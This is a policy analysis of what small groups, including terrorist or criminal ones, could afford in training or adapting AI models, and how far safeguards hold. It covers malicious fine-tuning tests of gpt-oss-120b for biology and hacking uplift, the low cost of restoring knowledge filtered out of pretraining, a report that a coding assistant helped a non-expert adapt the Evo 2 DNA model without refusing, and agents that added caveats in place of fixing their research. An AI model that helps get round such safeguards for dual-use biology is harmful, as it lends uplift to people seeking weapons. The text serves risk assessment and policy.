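Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tested how capable a skilled attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had experience with reinforcement learning and could collect specialist data, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

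They compared the results with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

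Cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. The model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, and specialist practice did little to fix these problems.

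OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI had an interest in a result that would let it release the model, but its tests also assumed an attacker with better training methods than most small groups would have. OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing open models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

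A more important gap in the study is that the researchers did not try restoring some hazardous biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. They had indirect evidence that restoring it might not help much. OpenAI had also roughly halved some other biology data for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. But halving a subject's data is a much weaker test than removing the dangerous part of it.

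The result suggests that how capable a model an attacker can produce depends more on the starting model than on how they adapt it. That is reassuring about gpt-oss, but developers have since published stronger models, including Kimi K3. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Knowledge left out of pretraining

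To test models that had never learned material related to biological threats, O'Brien and colleagues removed documents that might contain it, trained models from scratch on the rest, and compared them with a model trained on everything. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the filtered models did just as well on unrelated subjects.

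The filtered models substantially resisted retraining through 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge afterwards. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as the point where the knowledge came back, but O'Brien and colleagues report only that the models resisted until then. The run's $50 cost is therefore better read as a lower bound for full recovery.

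Even so, the true cost could be many times higher and a group with $1 million could still easily afford it. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 can almost certainly run more. They think the data could be the real obstacle. The harmless stand-in material and tests they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material might be harder to obtain. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

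Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Other safeguards reduced this ability, but none of the models held up against supplied information and further training together. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool may offer little extra help, because a person could use the same tool directly.

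Two papers try to make the missing knowledge harder to restore, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Restoring the knowledge in their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then took almost nine times as much retraining as it did after document filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found only about a twofold advantage for token filtering at 1 billion parameters.

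Glarou and Jaggi's method interrupts pretraining at intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Restoring its performance on such text took 20 times as many tokens as with document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But the requirement was still small, rising from 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million, which is about half a minute of training on one H100 for a model of that size. The model trained this way remained worse than the filtered one at medical questions for longer than that, so the training needed to restore text prediction may understate the work needed to restore a model's skills.

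If the same twentyfold factor applied to the $50 run, it would cost $1,000. Filtering may stop a casual user, and it could matter a lot where the missing data is scarce. But it does not make compute a serious obstacle for any of the three illustrative groups.

### Specialised biological models

Biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Many are small enough for a group to train from scratch, so the assumption so far that pretraining is the expensive part does not always hold for them. Developers also typically publish the models' weights.

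Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, is one of the largest. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*, a review, reports that it has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the units of DNA. At six operations per parameter for each nucleotide, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Its predecessor was far smaller, with 7 billion parameters and just over 300 billion nucleotides of training data, according to Arc Institute's *Evo* page. The table shows estimated training costs for these and other models, assuming $3.92 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed.

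| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of final training run |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 10^20 | $270 |
| Largest protein model of Maiwald and colleagues | 5.7 × 10^21 | $15,000 |
| Evo | 1.3 × 10^22 | $34,000 |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | $6.1 million |
| GPT-4 | more than 10^25 | more than $27 million |

A group with $1 million could pay for any of the first three runs many times over. Evo 2 may have cost more than the table suggests. Its training took several months on over 2,000 H100s, and three months at that scale would cost about $17 million today. The $100 million group could easily afford that, but the $10 million group could not. A policy that applied only to training runs above 10^25 FLOP would not cover any of these biological models.

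Low cost alone does not make these models dangerous. Evo 2 can predict the effects of genetic mutations and generate new DNA sequences, and *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes using the earlier Evo models to design working genes. But a generated sequence still has to be built and tested in living cells, and *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, written soon after Evo 2's release, noted that nobody had done this with the genomes it generated. Later laboratory work may have changed that. Evo 2 also cannot run an experiment or advise a novice in plain language when one fails, so its user needs biological knowledge and a laboratory.

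Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* identifies models that predict a pathogen's properties, such as how easily it spreads, as particularly relevant to security. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes to reduce security risks. Maiwald and colleagues tested a similar precaution by training protein models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but did about as well as before on most others. The effect was larger in bigger models, although about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences came from a single family of viruses.

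Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80. For language models, Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original compute. The protein models showed the opposite pattern, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. That seems doubtful, because the cost rose roughly in proportion to size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, and at that rate a model as large as Evo 2 would need about $1,000. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or to the data needed to train them may also be necessary. They see promise in controlling data because their models needed sequences from a viral family to predict that family well, but most of the relevant protein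 data is already public. Their tests measured how well models predict properties of viral proteins, and nobody has established how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

Adapting a downloadable model may also require less expertise than before. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a non-expert adapted Evo 2 in a weekend using Anthropic's Claude Code, which never refused to help. It rates the resulting misuse risk "most likely low" because other public models already outperform Evo 2. Anthropic could have refused that help, so access controls on general models may still slow the misuse of specialised ones for as long as the people adapting them need a hosted assistant.

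## From the price of one training run to the full bill

The costs given so far mostly cover the chips used in a single successful run. Companies usually spend several times as much on the other work of building a model, although a group copying an existing model can avoid some of that work.

### What DeepSeek's figures cover

DeepSeek reported that V3, an open-weight model it released in December 2024, cost $5.576 million to train. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reaches that figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The hours divide as follows:

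- Pretraining: 2,664,000 hours, or $5.328 million
- Further training on longer texts: 119,000 hours, or $238,000
- Post-training: 5,000 hours, or $10,000

The reported number of chip-hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict that a model like V3 would need about 2.5 million. At November's median H100 price of $3.92 per hour, the reported hours would cost $10.9 million.

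DeepSeek states that the total leaves out its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries. V3 took two of its main design features from V2, an earlier DeepSeek model that had shown they worked, and learned from one of the company's R1 reasoning models during post-training. The $5.6 million covers the development of neither model. The run also went unusually smoothly, as DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved copy and repeat part of the training.

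R1's published cost is even lower, at $294,000. This covers turning V3's base model into a reasoning model, mainly through reinforcement learning. The base model cost roughly $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to only $82,000. A commentary on DeepSeek's figures, *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!*, adds 198 hours on the same chips for R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor. Together the two runs cost about $285,000, nearly all of the total. DeepSeek also did early experiments with smaller models on older A100 chips.

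The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Estimates can differ this much even if they assume the same cost for the final run, depending on whether they include research, staff and the purchase of the chips.

### Renting and owning the chips

A company that buys chips can use them again after a training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, therefore charged each run only for the value that its chips lost while it lasted:

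cost = *V* × (*h* / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10.

*V* is the value of one chip at the start of the run, including its share of the servers and network. *h* is the number of chip-hours, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.14 comes from how fast newer chips were improving, and it means a chip loses about 28% of its value in its first year.

Suppose DeepSeek had paid $26,000 for each chip, the price of an H100 in 2025. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a chip by 1.64 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the network, which gives a *V* of about $52,400. The costs would then be:

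- Value lost during V3's 2.788 million chip-hours: $5.4 million
- Purchase of all 2,048 chips with servers and network: $107 million

The first figure is close to DeepSeek's own, but a group that wanted to own the cluster would need the second amount before it could start training. The gap was just as large for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its final run cost $40 million in lost hardware value and energy, on hardware that cost $800 million to buy.

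The same multipliers raise the price of the 1,200 H100s considered earlier from $31 million to $63 million. The $100 million group could still afford them, and might get much of the money back by reselling them.

### Experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They estimated that developing a model, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation, fine-tuning and the final run, took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run alone. Including this extra compute raised the estimated hardware cost of GPT-4 from about $40 million to $90 million.

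With company shares counted as part of staff pay, staff made up 29% to 49% of the four models' total cost, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. The estimate assumed median pay of $330,000 a year and left out the cost of acquiring data and of most data centre infrastructure. The models date from 2020 to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, so this breakdown is mainly useful as history.

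More recent evidence suggests that experiments take a larger share. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what MiniMax and Z.ai each spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs of their released models. It uses documents the two companies published before going public, and adds an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total for each $1 of final run |
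|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The rest went to testing ideas at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models that the companies never released. OpenAI's figure is the least certain because Epoch AI based it on press reports that relied partly on projections.

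These multiples are higher than those of Cottier and colleagues partly because they cover a whole company's research, including work on models that had not yet been released. A group trying to make one model has no reason to pay for that. Multiplying V3's $10.9 million at current prices by the older range gives a total compute bill of $13 million to $44 million, while the company-wide multiples give $48 million to $114 million. The lower range seems to fit a small group better, though the team would have to make very few mistakes to stay near the bottom of it.

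### What developers have disclosed

Developers often publish chip-hours but rarely a full bill. The table converts their figures to current prices. It draws partly on *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to train their own models, and on *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Disclosed training | Cost today |
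|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million H800 hours | $10.9 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million H100 hours | $8.2 million |
| Apertus-70B | About 6 million H200 hours | $23.5 million |
| Olmo 3 32B | About 1.4 million H100 hours | $5.4 million |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | 258,000 H800 hours | $1.0 million |
| Trinity Large, base model | 1.6 million B300 hours | $13 million |

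The table uses the H100 price of $3.92 for every chip except the B300, for which it uses the slightly older B200's price of $7.99. H200s generally cost more than H100s, so training Apertus would probably cost more than the table shows.

The most useful disclosure is about Trinity Large, which the American start-up Arcee AI released in January 2026. The company said the whole effort cost $20 million, including compute, salaries, data, storage and operations, in a post that Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects quotes. That covered four models over six months, though some press reports treat it as the price of the final model alone. The Decoder reports that the base model trained for 33 days on 2,048 B300 chips, which is 1.6 million chip-hours. If Arcee paid about $5 per chip-hour, roughly the rental price of a B200 at the time, that run cost about $8 million, or 40% of the total.

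Arcee had never trained a model near this size from scratch. Its previous attempt was a 4.5-billion-parameter model, while Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Arcee therefore shows what a newcomer can do with years of post-training experience and two specialist partners, Prime Intellect and DatologyAI. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) names 23 people from Arcee and Prime Intellect, as well as DatologyAI's team.

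The $20 million bought a model that trailed the best open-weight models. Raschka, in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, judges that Trinity roughly matched GLM-4.5, an older open-weight model from Z.ai, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 set a new record for open-weight models in the same month. A group that only wanted a model as good as Trinity could have downloaded GLM-4.5 for free. Spending the $20 million would make sense only if the group needed something that no published model offered.

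### Data, training environments and running costs

Arcee did not say how much it spent on data. A small group can download good general text for free, but specialised data, such as the biology data in the previous section, may be expensive or unavailable.

Reinforcement learning also needs training environments, which are sets of tasks with software that lets the model attempt them and scores the result. For a coding task, the environment might be a copy of a faulty program and a test of whether the model has fixed it. MiniMax's figure of $530,000 for M1's reinforcement learning, or $1.0 million at current prices, covers chip time but not building the environments. They are easiest to build where a computer can check the answer. Checking a laboratory procedure requires somebody to carry it out, so more chips would do little to help a group train a model in practical laboratory work.

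Running the model costs a small group much less than it costs a company serving the public. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion running its models in 2024, according to Epoch AI. A group working for itself needs only enough chips to hold one copy. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would not fit in the memory of a standard server with eight H100s. Two such servers would cost $549,000 a year at $3.92 per chip-hour. Storing the parameters at lower precision could fit the model on one server, for about $275,000 a year.

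The $10 million group can afford that. For the $1 million group, running a large model for a year could use up half the budget, which is a good reason to use a smaller model.

### What a follower can skip

Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do, because followers can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Most of the difference between MiniMax and OpenAI disappears if the calculation leaves out MiniMax's video models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

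Arcee's experience shows more clearly what a follower can and cannot skip. Its team spent about two months choosing a design from published research, favouring methods that another developer had already used at scale. It adopted Muon, a newer way of adjusting a model's weights, partly because Moonshot had trained a large Kimi model with it. It took its method of dividing the model into specialised parts from DeepSeek. It decided against two other published methods because it was already trying so many new things that the cause of a failure would have been hard to find.

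The borrowed design did not work immediately. Trinity sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, and training has to spread tokens fairly evenly among them. The first attempts at training Trinity Large were unstable, and Sirovatka and colleagues had to change the rule that balanced the experts. One possible replacement looked good early in training but became unstable later. Separately, a published rule for splitting long numbers into tokens took minutes to process some documents.

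These are examples of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a job and find hard to write down. A team can publish its final recipe without recording every fault it met, or how it decided that a run with problems was worth saving. Arcee reduced the risk by training smaller models first. One of these, Trinity Mini, took about 45 days on 512 chips, which is a large expense for a small group.

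Even a team with a proven recipe has to tune it. For one stage of post-training, *Olmo 3* describes trying four learning rates, which control how much each example changes the model, on 256 chips each for 36 hours. At $3.92 per chip-hour, that search would cost $145,000. A later stage should have taken less than a day but took several because the cluster was unreliable. Reinforcement learning also needed repeated experiments, since there is less theory to predict which settings will suit a given base model.

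Published methods therefore save later developers most of the search for a good design, but less of the work of getting it to run. A group planning a serious crime would also have more trouble getting help than Arcee, which could hire partners openly and ask other researchers for advice. The group would have to find skilled people who share its aims or can be kept ignorant of them.

### AI agents as engineers

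AI agents might replace some of those skilled people. Anthropic reports that its models could make a small model's training code run about three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. The company tested its own models, on a task with a clear numerical score. Agents have become much better at this kind of work, but faster code doesn't necessarily mean that a project needs fewer people.

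A more independent test gives a mixed picture. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and chips for experiments. Members of the original research teams reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

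The agents nevertheless did all the engineering the research required. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty chip environments and produced code that reproduced their results. The only technical obstacle that needed a human was a fault in the software connecting the model to its tools. Nine of eleven colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

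Their research judgement was much worse. The agents started with sensible ideas, then abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their drafts were inadequate, they added caveats instead of trying a different approach. Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

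Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have since appeared, so the rejections are weak evidence of what agents will be able to do next year.

For a small group trying to copy an existing model, the engineering result matters more than the rejections, because the group needs to reach a known score rather than produce a publishable idea. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts at some tasks of that kind, such as training a small language model faster. But the agents' poor judgement could still be costly. Ignoring a warning wastes a few thousand dollars in a six-day experiment and could waste millions in a large training run.

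A group using agents can therefore probably manage with fewer engineers, but somebody still has to decide when to stop a run or change direction. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Those researchers were already experts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety document for the model does not mention this contribution.

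The strongest agents are also hosted models, so a group that depends on them for labour is still subject to access controls. But ordinary training code looks the same whatever its purpose, so the provider may see no reason to refuse. A group could instead use a downloadable agent, though it would get weaker help. As downloadable agents improve, providers will have less influence over how much labour a small group can obtain.

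### What real groups have had

A violent non-state group can have a budget of this size. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people and injured thousands when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, could have paid for an effort like Arcee's. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia, and estimates of its wealth range from several hundred million dollars to about $1 billion. A commonly cited estimate for its chemical weapons programme is $30 million, or roughly twice that in today's money.

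Aum's money did not reliably produce weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the think tank CNAS that drew on interviews with imprisoned members, concluded that the group's biological programme failed. Aum tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax and released material several times without any known deaths. Later genetic analysis identified the anthrax from one attempt as a harmless vaccine strain. The chemical programme was much more successful, and Danzig and colleagues consider it more capable than the subway attack suggests, but it never reached the large-scale production Aum had planned.

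Aum recruited science graduates, bought equipment and kept working through repeated accidents. But in biology, it lacked people who could tell what was going wrong and fix it. Its failures are evidence that money cannot easily replace such people, at least when a group has to find them among its own followers.

Mistakes are probably less of an obstacle when training a model than when making a biological weapon. Software measures the model's error throughout a run, so a team can often see a problem within hours, and the team can copy working code exactly. A group like Aum might therefore train a model successfully and still fail in the laboratory. Whether the model could supply the skill that Aum lacked depends on how much of that skill text can convey and whether the group would recognise bad advice.

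Criminal groups have large budgets too. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that the ransomware gang Conti, which locked organisations' computers and demanded payment, took at least $180 million in 2021, nine times the cost of Arcee's project. Conti had to share its takings with the people who carried out many of the attacks. But it also paid salaries to programmers, according to chats leaked in 2022, so it was much closer than Aum to having the right staff.

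A profit-seeking gang would train its own model only if the model earned more than it cost, and the gang can download strong models for free. Aum had less reason to care about a financial return, but spending $20 million on a model would have left it with less money for weapons. The groups most able to pay for training may therefore see little point in it as long as developers keep publishing models that meet their needs.

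### Three budgets

The table below divides each budget into three equal parts: one for the final run, one for experiments and failed runs, and one for everything else. Total compute is then twice that of the final run, within the range of Cottier and colleagues. The estimates assume that:

- an H100 costs $3.92 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed
- an engineer costs $330,000 a year
- running a large model on 16 H100s costs $549,000 a year
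- reinforcement learning on the scale of R1's costs $576,000, which is DeepSeek's $294,000 at the current chip price

| | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run from scratch | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| H100s needed to finish in three months | About 40 | About 390 | About 3,900 |
| Everything else | One engineer for a year, with no money for data or running the model | Eight engineers and a large model running for a year, with little left for data | 60 engineers for a year, with $13 million for data and running the model |
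| Comparable training compute | About a sixth of Qwen3-30B-A3B's | About the same as Trinity Large's | Slightly above the 10^25 FLOP that GPT-4 exceeded |
| Using a downloaded model instead | One round of reinforcement learning, six months of running the model and half a year of one engineer's time | Five rounds, a year of running the model, 12 engineers for a year and $2.6 million for data | Thirty rounds, 100 engineers for a year and about $50 million for data, further pretraining and running the model |

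The estimates in the $10 million column are optimistic for training from scratch. Arcee spent $20 million on an effort with a final run of about that size, even though chips were cheaper then and it had experienced partners. A more typical new team with $10 million would probably have to train a smaller model. The $100 million group has much more room for mistakes, but it would have to find 3,900 chips and dozens of skilled people without attracting attention.

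The $1 million group would do far better with a downloaded model. It could afford one serious attempt at adding a skill and would have almost nothing left if that attempt failed. If the downloaded model already has the skill, the group can skip the training and spend the money on running the model.

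## Whether danger lies at a fixed level or moves with the frontier

A small group can get better models every year and still remain far behind the leading companies, but for some harms that gap protects nobody. A fraudster who clones a voice only needs a copy good enough to fool a frightened relative, whether or not a company has a better voice model. A hacker attacking a bank, however, may face software that the bank has already checked with a stronger model. The fourth premise of the argument against access controls holds only if at least one grave harm is like voice fraud, where a fixed level of capability is enough.

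### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed capability threshold is the ability needed to do a particular harm, whatever models other people have. A relative threshold is the ability needed to beat defenders who use better models. If *P_g*(*t*) is the performance of the group's best model at time *t*, and *P_d*(*t*) is that of the defenders' best model, harm becomes feasible when:

- Fixed threshold: *P_g*(*t*) ≥ *T*
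- Relative threshold: *P_g*(*t*) ≥ *P_d*(*t* − *s*) − *m*

*T* is a constant. Defenders take time *s* to turn a new model into working protection, and *m* is how much weaker the attacker's model can be and still succeed. *m* is large in fields that favour attack, and *s* is large in those that patch slowly.

A group whose models keep improving will eventually pass a fixed threshold, unless its performance levels off below *T*, but it may never pass a relative one. Suppose *m* is zero and the group's models match those the defenders had six months earlier. If defenders need three months to deploy protection, their defences rely on better models than the attack does. If they need a year, the attack relies on the better model despite the defenders' lead.

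### The convergence argument of 2025

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even an exponentially growing budget eventually buys very little advantage. They compare a leading model with a "meek" one, which a developer trains on a constant budget. Their argument rests on a scaling law in which the loss falls as a power of compute *C*:

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *A* *C*^−α.

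*L*₀, the loss that no model can remove, is set at 1.7, *A* at 1,070 and α at 0.155. With this α, doubling the compute removes only about 10% of the loss above *L*₀.

Both developers start with $1,000, which buys 10^20 operations. Each year better chips multiply the compute that a dollar buys by 1.4, and better methods multiply its effect by 2.8, so the constant budget gains a factor of 3.92. The leader gets the same improvements and also spends 3.57 times as much each year, for a total factor of 14. After *t* years the difference in loss is

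Δ*L* = *A*(3.92^*t* × 10^20)^−α − *A*(14^*t* × 10^20)^−α.

| Years | Loss above 1.7, constant budget | Loss above 1.7, leader | Difference | Leader's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | $3,570 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | $46,000 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | $581,000 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | $338 million |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | $114 trillion |

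The difference in loss peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the gap in budgets keeps growing. The last row is unrealistic, since a single training run would cost about as much as the world economy produces in a year. This barely affects the argument, because the difference in loss hardly changed when Gundlach and his co-authors stopped the budget growth after five years.

A group's gap to the frontier peaks a set time after its starting budget was a leading one, whatever the size of that budget. If GPT-4's reported cost was the leading budget of 2023, a group with $100 million would be furthest behind in about 2026. If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold a year instead of 2.8-fold, the peak would come after two years and be about 40% lower.

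A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal statistical observer would need to tell which model predicts it better. By their formula, an observer allowed a 5% chance of error would need 13 tokens when the gap in loss peaks, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. They also convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The gap in scores rises and falls in the same way, but the leader stays ahead for longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row.

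The real data are mixed. Models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models on a harder version of the exam. But when size was used as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap between small and large models looked constant or even growing. The evidence for convergence is therefore stronger for the cost of running a model than for the compute used to train it.

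The paper also names two situations in which the argument may fail. First, reinforcement learning and artificial data can teach a model things not found in human text, so the model is no longer approaching a fixed target. Second, in a contest such as the one between attackers and defenders, a player can win by finding a situation that the opponent handles badly, so a tiny difference in average loss may decide the outcome.

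### The correction of 2026

All three researchers also worked on a paper that limits the claim. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures performance. They consider any measure *P*(*C*) that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute grows. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor *a* each year and the leader's by a larger factor *b*, both greater than 1. The gap closes if

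*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀) → 0

as *t* grows, for every such *a* and *b* and every starting amount *C*₀.

Every bounded measure meets this condition. A test score cannot exceed 100%, for example, so the leader's score levels off and the follower's approaches the same limit. For unbounded measures, the result needs the mild assumption that the rate at which *P* rises with log log *C* eventually either stops falling or stops rising. The gap then closes if and only if *P* grows more slowly than log log *C*, meaning that *P*(*C*) ÷ log log *C* tends to zero.

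The double logarithm marks the boundary because the second logarithm turns a constant ratio into a constant difference. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are *t* log *a* + log *C*₀ and *t* log *b* + log *C*₀. The difference between these keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log *b* ÷ log *a*. With growth factors of 3.92 and 14, that ratio is 1.93 and the difference after the second logarithm approaches 0.66, so the gap never closes.

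Very few useful measures grow more slowly than log log *C*, which rises only from 3.83 to 4.09 when compute increases a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP. The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025 rises much faster, in proportion to log *C*, so the leader's advantage on that scale keeps growing.

In chess, a player's share of wins cannot exceed 100%, but strength may have no upper limit. If two players have strengths γ₁ and γ₂, the first wins a share γ₁ ÷ (γ₁ + γ₂) of their games. A cheap smartphone can already beat the human world champion, so further improvements in the best chess programs make no difference to that match. They do reduce the share of games the phone would win against those programs.

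### A fixed task and the length of a task

Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible with a tolerable chance of failure. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and the best one, while the second will always prefer the best.

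Both may be observing the same improvement. If an agent fails at each step with probability ε, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability (1 − ε)^*n*. The longest task it completes with probability *q* has about

*n* ≈ −log *q* ÷ ε

steps. Suppose the leader's agent fails on 0.1% of steps and the follower's on 1%. On a ten-step task, they succeed 99% and 90% of the time. At even odds, the leader's agent can complete about 690 steps and the follower's 69. Later the failure rates fall to 0.001% and 0.1%. The gap on the ten-step task shrinks from nine percentage points to one, but the leader's agent can now complete about 69,000 steps and the follower's only 690.

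To see how this might develop over time, Fogelson and colleagues use results from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long they take a person. They assume that the length at which the leading model succeeds half the time doubles every seven months. A model with a constant budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed, starting level with the leader at GPT-4 in March 2023. Their constants give:

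| Years after GPT-4 | Success on a four-hour task, leader | Success on a four-hour task, constant budget | Task length, leader | Task length, constant budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 41% | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 99.9% | 92% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |
| 15 | Nearly 100% | 99.5% | 5.4 million hours | 1,750 hours |

Fogelson and colleagues call these curves stylised, and nobody should take a task of 5.4 million hours literally. METR has measured faster progress since 2024, so the dates are probably too late. But the table shows that convergence can be slow. Five years after the two models start level, they are 46 points apart on the four-hour task. Convergence would take longer if leading companies kept their best methods secret.

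A model can still reach a fixed danger threshold while falling further behind the leader. If some harm needs an agent that can complete a 40-hour task half the time, the model with a constant budget cannot do it after five years but can after ten. Over the same period, the leader's advantage in task length grows from about 34 hours to about 14,000 hours. Neither the size of the gap nor its growth is therefore evidence of whether a small group is dangerous. Even when the gap is narrow, both models may be below the threshold.

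Measures of performance also don't measure harm. Suppose a model misbehaves half as often each year, but each incident does three times as much damage because the model can do more. Its failure rate approaches zero while the expected damage grows by half every year. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that automating a phishing campaign, or guiding a novice through key steps in making a weapon, may depend mostly on crossing a fixed level of capability. The number of targets an attacker can reach and the speed of an attack have no such limit. How capable a model must be to adapt to an active defender depends on how good the defender is.

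### Defenders with stronger models

Leading companies could use their lead to fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues suggest they could also offer tools that detect attacks or disinformation. They might keep their advantage even where performance has stopped improving, because a company with more compute can run more copies of its model, or run them faster.

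A head start helps only if defenders finish in time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers a developer that gives selected defenders a model and releases it to everyone τ years later. The chance that a defender deploys protection before the release, and before an adversary gets an equivalent model some other way, is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ).

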